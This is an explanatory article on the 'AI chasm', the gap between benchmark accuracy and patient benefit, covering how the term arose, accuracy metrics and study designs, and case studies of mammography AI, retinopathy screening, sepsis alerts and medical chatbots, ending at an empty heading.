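# The "AI chasm": gaps between benchmark accuracy and real-world benefit

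## Two meanings of "AI chasm"

The phrase "AI chasm" has two meanings. In medicine, it is the gap between an algorithm that gives accurate answers in a study and one that clinicians use and that researchers have shown to help patients. *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* (Keane and Topol, 2018), by an eye specialist and a cardiologist, brought the phrase to medical readers. The other meaning is much wider. *Rebooting AI* (Marcus and Davis, 2019), a book for general readers by a cognitive scientist and a computer scientist, uses it for the gap between what people meant AI to achieve and what it does.

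### An older phrase from the software trade

Keane and Topol treated the phrase as already in use, writing of the "so-called 'AI Chasm'". For it they cited a US Food and Drug Administration page about the approval route for new kinds of device, apparently through a numbering error. The phrase's most likely source is "Crossing the AI Chasm", a talk given in Seville in November 2016 by Simon Chan, who had started a machine-learning platform named PredictionIO. The abstract, in the Apache Software Foundation's *ApacheCon Seville 2016* (2016), credits the "crossing the chasm" theory, which is well known among start-ups. That theory comes from a 1991 book by Geoffrey Moore. According to TechHQ's *Have we crossed the AI chasm yet?*, Moore's chasm lies between a product's early adopters and the more sceptical pragmatists who wait to see how it turns out.

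Chan instead placed the chasm between the laboratory and the working product. He argued that companies had spent heavily on AI research and then struggled to turn impressive results into working software. Scherlund (2016), in *Machine learning innovator, Simon Chan, tempers the white noise*, reposted part of a journalist's account of the talk. Chan pointed out that people mostly learn machine learning on a fixed set of data, whereas a live application has to keep learning from new users. He also said that customers "need to see the value".

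A later article, *Crossing the AI Chasm*, is almost certainly also by Chan, since its writer mentions having just given the talk at ApacheCon. It argues that putting research into production, and giving customers real value from it, is often harder than "developing a scientifically sound algorithm". Keane and Topol's definition contains the same five-word phrase. They probably took it from Chan, although their eleven references do not include Chan's work.

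### From use to benefit

Keane and Topol wrote the 2018 editorial in response to a trial of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and gives a result without a doctor reading them. They define the chasm as the gulf between developing a sound algorithm and "its use in any meaningful real-world applications", and describe two obstacles. The first is generalisation, because an algorithm can work well on a small dataset from one population but fail on people elsewhere or on images from another kind of scanner. The second is turning code written to prove a concept into a medical device that regulators will accept, which usually means rewriting it from scratch under a quality management system. Keane and Topol doubted that clinicians could do this without an industry partner or similar commercial backing.

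That definition does not mention patients. Keane and Topol discuss them in a different paragraph, where they ask whether people with diabetes end up with good eyesight, or at least no worse eyesight, when the software does the screening. They also wrote the two paragraphs with different readers in mind. They thought machine-learning researchers knew that they must test a model on new data but undervalued studies that follow patients forward in time, while clinical researchers underestimated the engineering needed to cross the chasm. By the 2018 definition, an algorithm could therefore cross the chasm by going on sale and working as advertised at a new hospital, even if nobody knew whether it had helped patients.

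Within months, in a January 2019 review of medical AI in *Nature Medicine*, Topol used the phrase for the gap between accuracy and benefit. A model with an AUC of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1 on a common scale of accuracy, is worth little until somebody shows that it improves patients' outcomes. In a way, this brought back Chan's point about customers and value, which the editorial's definition had dropped.

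Both meanings are still in use. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Dental Medicine*, a 2025 dental review, uses the older one, a gap between a model and its practical application. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, from 2023, describes the chasm as a "know-do gap" and locates the problem in implementation, because patients have benefited in only a few real settings. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) describe a distance between "a working algorithm and demonstrated clinical utility", which is what Topol meant in 2019. The newer meaning is more demanding and is the one worth testing against cases, because a hospital can buy a tool and use it for years without benefiting anyone.

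### What accuracy figures measure

A diagnostic model usually gives each person a score. Its makers choose a threshold, and the software flags everyone who scores above it. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, because the software catches more of the people who are ill, but reduces specificity, because it also flags more of those who are healthy.

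The receiver operating characteristic curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The *AUC* is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC measures the ranking as a whole and does not depend on the choice of threshold, but a clinic has to work with one threshold.

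A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants to know something else again, namely how likely this person is to be ill. That is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a fraction *p* of the people tested have it, then:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

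In a hypothetical example, two clinics each give 1,000 people the same test, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

| | Clinic where 20% are ill | Clinic where 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 174 | about 17 |
| Missed cases | 26 | about 3 |
| False alarms | 72 | about 88 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 71% | about 16% |

The software has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC in both columns, but at the second clinic five in six alarms are false. This matters when reading studies, because researchers often need to enrol an unusually high proportion of sick people to measure sensitivity. Keane and Topol observed that the IDx-DR trial gave preference to patients with poorly controlled diabetes for this reason, and they expected the rarity of disease in screening to be a problem for later studies too. A positive predictive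 value from such an enriched study will overstate the share of alarms that are correct at an ordinary clinic.

### What each kind of study can establish

In a *retrospective* study, researchers run the model on records that already exist. This is quick, but it tends to make the model look better than it is. Keane and Topol mention retrospective studies of eye images with AUCs as high as 0.99, better than IDx-DR's results in its trial, and they considered the drop unsurprising. *External validation* means testing a model on people or sites other than those used to build it. It tests whether the model generalises, but it can also be retrospective, because researchers can do it with old records.

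A *prospective* study enrols people first and then follows them, so it tests the model in the conditions of a working clinic. But a prospective study of accuracy only compares the software's answers with the right answers. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers need an interventional study, ideally a *randomised trial*, in which they assign people by chance to receive the tool or not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects, so the tool is the likely cause of any difference in outcome. Keane and Topol wanted interventional studies for AI, but accepted that a randomised trial may not be feasible or warranted in every case.

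Such trials remain scarce. Xu and colleagues began with 43,394 records and examined 275 closely. Prospective and external validation were uncommon even among these, and only 13 included any measure of workflow or process. The filter favoured reviews and papers that mentioned prospective or randomised evaluation, deployment or economics, so the shortage is probably worse across the wider literature. For language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the August 2026 review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports 1,048 studies in real clinical settings between January 2022 and September 2025, and 19 prospective randomised trials. Another 3,561 studies used simulations or examination-style questions.

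A randomised trial can also measure the wrong thing. A *surrogate outcome* is something easy to measure, such as cancers detected, that stands in for what patients care about, such as survival. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, a 2024 review, describes a team that tested an AI tool by counting conversations between clinicians and patients about serious illness. The team assumed that more conversations would lead to care closer to patients' wishes and less aggressive treatment near death. When it measured other outcomes with the same tool, it found no effect on hospice enrolment, length of hospital stay, deaths in hospital or admissions to intensive care at the end of life.

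Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, ranks more accurate and comprehensive reading of medical images as AI's main contribution to medicine so far, and cites randomised trials as proof. Better reading is a real achievement, but by the standard Topol set in 2019, it is still a proxy for better health.

### The steps between a correct answer and a healthier patient

An accurate model helps a patient only if its output is correct at the new site and a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it. The action must then leave the patient better off than they would have been without the tool, since a doctor may well have found the disease anyway.

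Because each step depends on the one before, the losses multiply. In the earlier example of a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, the imaginary test finds about 17 of the 20 sick people. If clinicians see nine in ten of the alarms for those 17, believe four in five of the ones they see, and act on nine in ten of the ones they believe, and if treatment helps half of the patients who get it, then five or six of the 20 end up better off. These figures are invented and fairly generous, and the test has 87% sensitivity. It also gives 88 healthy people a false alarm, and some of them will go through further tests.

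The steps also affect one another. A clinician who finds that five in six alarms are false has good reason to stop trusting them, and will then ignore some of the true ones. The August 2026 review, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, lists causes of failure that fit this chain closely: data that drift from what the model was trained on, disrupted workflow, alarm fatigue, and clinicians who do not follow the advice. Only the drift makes the model's answers less accurate. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, by Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, likewise separates difficulties in the science of machine learning from the logistical difficulties of deploying it.

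Accuracy studies test only the first step, so no number of them can show whether a tool is beneficial. A randomised trial with a well-chosen outcome tests the whole chain at once, but if the result is disappointing, researchers can tell which step failed only if they recorded what clinicians did with the alarms.

### Marcus and Davis's AI Chasm

In "Mind the Gap", the first chapter of their book, Marcus and Davis describe "an enormous gap—we call it 'the AI Chasm'—between ambition and reality" (pp. 17–18). Their definition does not mention patients or trials. Wolff (2021) quotes the passage at length in *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them* to support Wolff's own alternative design for AI.

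In the argument around that sentence, Marcus and Davis held that the field had pursued narrow AI, systems that each do one task for which data are plentiful and easy to get, and had neglected the harder job of giving machines an understanding of the world. They feared that the field was stuck at a "local maximum", like a walker on top of a hill who has to go down before climbing a higher mountain. AI lacked broad intelligence, the ability to handle new problems and unfamiliar variations on old ones, and they expected this to continue unless the field took a fresh approach. In *Rebooting AI*, they also warn against reading too much into victories in closed systems with fixed rules. A computer had beaten people at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but in their view this did not mean that fully autonomous cars were close.

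They divide the AI Chasm into three gaps. The *gullibility gap* is people's tendency to credit a machine with understanding it lacks. People are poor at telling a machine's performance from a person's, especially when the machine does one thing well. The *illusory progress gap* is the mistake of taking progress on easy problems for progress on hard ones, such as concluding that driving must be next because a program has mastered chess. (This appears as the "easy/hard gap" in an online summary, Prometheusroot's *Rebooting AI*.) The *robustness gap* is the assumption that a system that works some of the time can soon work all of the time with a little more effort and data.

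All three are errors of human judgement that explain why people misjudge the width of the AI Chasm. The width itself depends on what machines can do, which can change even if people keep making the same errors.

### Where the two senses part

The medical and general senses share a concern about AI meeting unfamiliar conditions. Marcus and Davis complained, in a passage that Wolff also quotes, that narrow AI works only as long as "what it encounters isn't too different from what it has experienced before". Keane and Topol have the same worry about new patient populations and new scanners. Marcus has since addressed medicine directly in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, where he expects AI to be a major boon for medicine someday but doubts that general-purpose chatbots are up to the job yet.

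The two senses call for different evidence. The medical AI chasm concerns individual tools, and a trial can close it for one tool in the kind of patients who took part, but the result doesn't predict how other tools will perform. Marcus and Davis's AI Chasm is a claim about a whole field. They argue that the field has taken the wrong approach and predict that broad intelligence will stay missing without a new one. No single trial could confirm or refute that claim. "Ambition" is also a vague measure. The closest thing to a standard in the passage is AI that is "safe, smart, or reliable", and a system might become much smarter without becoming reliable.

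A system can cross one chasm without crossing the other. An image reader with no understanding of anything beyond its images could lengthen lives in a well-run trial, and Marcus and Davis's complaint would still apply. A machine with the broad intelligence they asked for would still not have crossed the medical chasm until somebody tried it on patients and measured what happened to them.

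## Reading mammograms and retinal photographs

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have used image-reading software since the late 1990s. The first generation spread across the United States before anyone knew whether it helped, and how it failed explains why researchers later set up a large randomised trial of its successor.

### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to follow them up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Three years later, American radiologists still used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

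The early studies favouring computer-aided detection (CAD) had mostly tested whether the software could mark cancers on selected images in a laboratory. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied ordinary practice instead. They pooled records from five US registries, covering 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of these and not for the other 129,807. The researchers used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed within a year.

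CAD made no difference to accuracy. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, a gap that chance could explain, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With CAD they found more in situ cancers (1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9), which have not spread beyond where they began, but no more invasive ones.

The study did not randomly assign women to CAD, so radiologists may have saved it for the harder images. To account for differences between radiologists, Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The evidence that CAD did harm is therefore fairly weak, but there is strong evidence against any large benefit, and it held up when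 they excluded each radiologist's first year with the software.

The likely reason is the number of false alarms. At best, CAD would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues calculated that a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find that one cancer. They also cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them.

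By the 2018 definition, CAD had fully crossed the AI chasm because it had regulatory approval, a billing code and most of the market. It cost American insurers and taxpayers over $400 million a year. Keane and Topol cited it as a warning of what can happen when nobody checks whether patients benefit.

### How MASAI divided the reading

Newer software uses deep learning, which picks up patterns from large numbers of labelled images. Its main test in breast screening is MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, in southwest Sweden. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Only 172 women opted out.

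In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software marked suspicious areas only on images that scored 8 or more, so most mammograms had no marks to dismiss. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

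Radiologists kept a good deal of control. Under the trial's rules, they were supposed to call back women with scores in roughly the top 1% for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women, which probably explains why false alarms hardly rose.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
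| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, invasive | 270 | 217 |
| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, though the confidence interval for the increase in cancers found is wide (9% to 51%). The 44.2% refers to readings rather than minutes, so the saving in working time could be larger or smaller. Whether the AI saves money depends on the price of the software.

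*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller gain in detection, about 20%, which just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got better at working with the software and came to trust it more. They also cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, where adding AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. Those studies used other software and fitted it into the work differently, so MASAI's 29% gain reflects its whole procedure for reading mammograms and may not carry over to a hospital that just installs an AI program.

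### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

A screening programme that finds more cancers may be catching dangerous tumours earlier, but it may also be picking up tumours that would never have caused symptoms or death, which doctors call overdiagnosis. A woman with such a tumour may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, yet she counts as a success in the detection figures. Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

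An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. These cancers tend to be aggressive. Harmless tumours are rarely among them, because they give a woman no reason to see a doctor. The number of interval cancers should therefore fall if better reading catches dangerous tumours in time, but stay the same if it only finds more harmless ones. For this kind of reason, as *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reports, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues have proposed interval cancers as a measure of how AI benefits patients.

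MASAI's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Jessie Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The AI group's rate was 12% lower. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group also had 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 19% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes.

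These percentages rest on a difference of 11 women out of about 106,000, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, notes was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect anywhere between about a third fewer interval cancers and nearly a fifth more. The researchers designed MASAI to test only whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior*, meaning that it did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it met that standard. The trial therefore gives good evidence that one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most mammograms, but only weak evidence that the software prevents interval cancers.

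The European panel also cites a significant rise in sensitivity. The table shows this rise, with radiologists catching 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. But overdiagnosis inflates sensitivity too. If all 76 extra cancers found in the AI group had been harmless and the software had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

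### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours at the start. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed cancer in 65 more women in the AI group, counting both screening and interval cancers. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The rest must be tumours that would otherwise have been found later, perhaps at the next screening round, or never. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these possibilities.

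The types of cancer detected give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. The software did not increase detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless (there were three in each group). It did increase detection of triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type, from 6 cases to 16. Hernström and colleagues stress these findings, and the European panel concluded that the extra cancers suggest clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, which look the least aggressive under a microscope. Finding those early will help some women, but they are also the cancers among which one would expect to see overdiagnosis if it were happening, so the panel's conclusion seems premature.

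The next screening round would be a better test. If the software found dangerous tumours early, radiologists should then see fewer advanced cancers in the AI group. In the first round, they found 73 cancers at stage 2 or above in the AI group and 76 in the control group. This small difference does not count against the software, because those tumours had already grown before the scan.

There is no evidence yet on how AI screening affects deaths. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, found that mortality results were still pending for every trial. It also found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a programme adopting AI could expect an AUC anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. MASAI tested one AI system in one country with one make of mammography machine, so a hospital elsewhere would be wise to test the software on its own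 patients first.

Organised screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 20% to 30%, but many countries have too few radiologists to read the images. Software that preserves this benefit with little more than half the readings is worth having even if it saves no additional lives. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the software tested in MASAI. It saves the health service radiologists' time, but patients benefit from that saving only if the radiologists spend the time on something that helps them.

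### IDx-DR and the photographs nobody could grade

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment can prevent much of the vision loss if doctors find the damage in time, but many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations. Software that could check their eyes during an ordinary visit to the doctor might therefore do more good than software that reads a retinal photograph slightly better than a specialist.

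The IDx-DR trial was a more demanding test than the retrospective studies that reported AUCs of 0.99, because it took place at ten primary care sites with the software locked beforehand. The researchers enrolled 900 people and could analyse 819. They measured a sensitivity of 87.2%, above the 85% target agreed with the regulator, and the product became the first fully autonomous AI diagnostic system approved for sale in the United States.

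Keane and Topol thought the margin thin. The confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could well have been below the 85% target. The analysis also left out 40 people whose photographs were too poor for the experts at the reading centre to grade. When the researchers counted all of these as errors, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the entire confidence interval, from 76.7% to 84.2%, was below the target. That assumption is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much a result can depend on what researchers do with bad photographs, and a clinic can't leave those patients out.

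Keane and Topol also raised practical doubts. The system needed one particular camera, which cost about $18,000 and required an operator. The software could not recognise other serious conditions that it was bound to encounter, such as a detached retina or a tumour in the eye. And the trial included too few people with the most severe retinopathy to establish whether IDx-DR would detect it, although these patients need urgent treatment to save their sight.

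### Google's system in Thailand

Poor photographs caused more trouble when Google deployed its own retinopathy software in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The software was supposed to give an answer within minutes.

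In the first six months, the system rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images as unfit to grade. Nurses often worked in rooms that were not dark enough for good photographs. The study's rules required nurses to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean another day off work and a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections held up the queue, and some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part.

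Most of the problems Beede and colleagues saw came from lighting, bandwidth and the burden of a wasted journey rather than the software's accuracy, so an accuracy study would have missed them. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later followed 7,651 patients at Thai screening sites and found that the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening retinopathy.

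### Whether more patients get examined and treated

Two randomised trials have tested whether instant results bring more people into care. In the ACCESS trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young Americans with diabetes either to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the usual-care group. The AI group's figure was almost guaranteed because the examination took place on the spot. The more informative result is that 64% of patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye doctor, compared with 22% of the usual-care group, who had no such result to act on.

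In Rwanda, Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues (2022) ran a trial, RAIDERS, with 275 patients who needed a referral. Some got their result from AI immediately, while the rest waited several days for a human grader. The share who attended the eye clinic was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second. Faster results appear to help, but nearly half of the patients who got them still did not go.

Both trials followed patients beyond diagnosis, but neither measured vision. Answering Keane and Topol's question about patients' eyesight requires a longer trial.

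### Whether to demand outcome trials

Developers can reasonably object that trials like MASAI are too slow and too expensive to require for every diagnostic tool, and Keane and Topol conceded some of this. In MASAI, almost five years passed between the first woman's mammogram and the interval cancer results, and the trial tested only version 1.7.0 of one product. It was also far too small to confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size would need around 1.2 million women, and a trial measuring deaths would take longer still.

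The complaint about cost is weaker. England's health service will invite nearly 700,000 women to join EDITH, a trial that has just begun, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the budget as £10 million, or about $13 million. At the rate Lehman and colleagues estimated, Americans were spending that much on CAD every 12 days.

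EDITH also shows how researchers can balance early results against longer follow-up. The University of Warwick's *Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH)* describes a plan to compare standard reading with using AI either to check after the human expert or to sort women into high and low risk beforehand. The primary outcomes are cancers detected and women called back, surrogates that the team can count quickly to give the health service an early answer. The team will then follow the women for another four years to see who develops cancer, which is closer to measuring benefit. Taylor-Phillips, who had argued for judging AI by interval cancers, is one of the two chief investigators.

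Outcome trials can be quite small. ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, used AI to select women who had a normal mammogram but a risk score in the top 6.9%, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. It randomly assigned 1,315 of these women to have an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the final results from November 2026. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had either an interval cancer, a large invasive tumour, or cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group.

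The trial could be small because the women were at high risk and the effect was large. If the two groups were similar in size, the rates amount to about 3 women in one and 17 in the other, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The trial randomized who had the MRI scan, not who was assessed by the AI, so it shows that MRI helps women whom this software selects, but not directly that the software selects better than a doctor using breast density would.

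Comparisons of mammograms read with and without CAD in routine practice were enough to show that it did not improve accuracy, so no outcome trial was needed. Smaller comparisons had already failed to show an improvement in 2007 and 2011. Insurers could have made continued payment depend on such a comparison from the start. If a tool is meant only to help doctors see better, failing to improve their accuracy in ordinary clinics is sufficient evidence that it does not work. Finding more cancers, as in MASAI, does not prove that patients benefit, because the additional cancers may include tumours that never needed treatment.

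Retinopathy screening is the better candidate for an exemption. If software finds the same disease that eye doctors already treat, and earlier trials have shown that the treatment preserves sight, researchers can combine the evidence without waiting years to see whether people lose their vision. They would still have to show that patients turn up for treatment, as the American and Rwandan trials began to do. They would also need to know how often the software misses the most severe cases, and IDx-DR's approval trial was too small to measure this.

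## Sepsis alerts and medical chatbots

A suspicious mass on a mammogram leads to a fairly fixed series of tests. There is often no such routine after an alert that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, or after a chatbot advises someone to call an ambulance, so somebody has to decide whether to believe the tool and what to do next. Several tools of this kind have given good answers without measurably helping patients.

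### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that recalculated each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct, and most of the correct alerts were for patients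 who received timely treatment anyway. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from what Epic and the Michigan team each counted as a prediction. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis and still count as a success. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests elsewhere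 gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the old version at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

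| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case starting within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Cleveland had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common in Cleveland. The last row counts every score above the threshold, so several alerts may concern one patient. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would spare staff many of them, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. When the model was right, its typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, which is early enough to make a difference.

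These figures leave out some of the most urgent cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Hospitals still have to care for them, as they do for patients like those in the IDx-DR trial whose photographs nobody could grade. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

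### Whether the alerts save lives

Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new version prevents deaths. The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert might do so comes from a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues of another system, TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), at five American hospitals. They looked at patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill patients were, they found that patients were nearly a fifth less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if confirmation came later or never.

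Nobody had assigned patients to a fast or a slow response, however. A patient with a high fever and an obvious infection probably gets a quick confirmation and standard treatment. A patient whose sepsis looks like heart failure gets a slower confirmation and may do worse for reasons unrelated to the alert. On a short-staffed ward at night, staff respond slowly to alerts, but the rest of care is slow too. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. The bias might also run the other way, since doctors may hurry to the sickest patients and so make a fast response look less useful than it is.

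A more basic problem is that every patient in the comparison had an alert. Even if a fast response saves lives, doctors might have treated many of these patients just as fast without TREWS. To measure what the software adds, a hospital would have to show the alerts for a random half of its patients and hide them for the rest.

Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in the emergency department at MetroHealth in 2022. They randomly assigned 598 patients to usual care or to usual care plus an alert, which put a flag in the patient's record and sent a message to a pharmacist. The typical patient in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. One small trial in one hospital doesn't establish that the model saves lives, but it suggests that a mediocre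 model can be useful if its alerts reach a person whose job is to act on them.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

A chatbot can advise patients without a clinician involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. They asked participants what might be wrong and what to do, with the second answer given on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models from spring 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

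The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

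Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. People with a chatbot were no better at choosing a course of action than people without one, and most in both groups chose wrongly.

Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out something important. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than if they had chosen at random. Because most of the suggestions were wrong, it is somewhat unfair to blame participants for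 ignoring good advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted these results. The models scored over 80% on exam questions about some of the conditions for which participants scored under 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the results were better than those of real participants and only weakly related to theirs.

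The participants were imagining an illness from a written description, while someone with a real headache knows more about it and has a stronger reason to keep asking. The models are also well out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a chatbot from late 2026 would perform. A newer model that asks better questions could get much of the information people leave out. Greater medical knowledge would help less, because all three models already named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when given the whole scenario.

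### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

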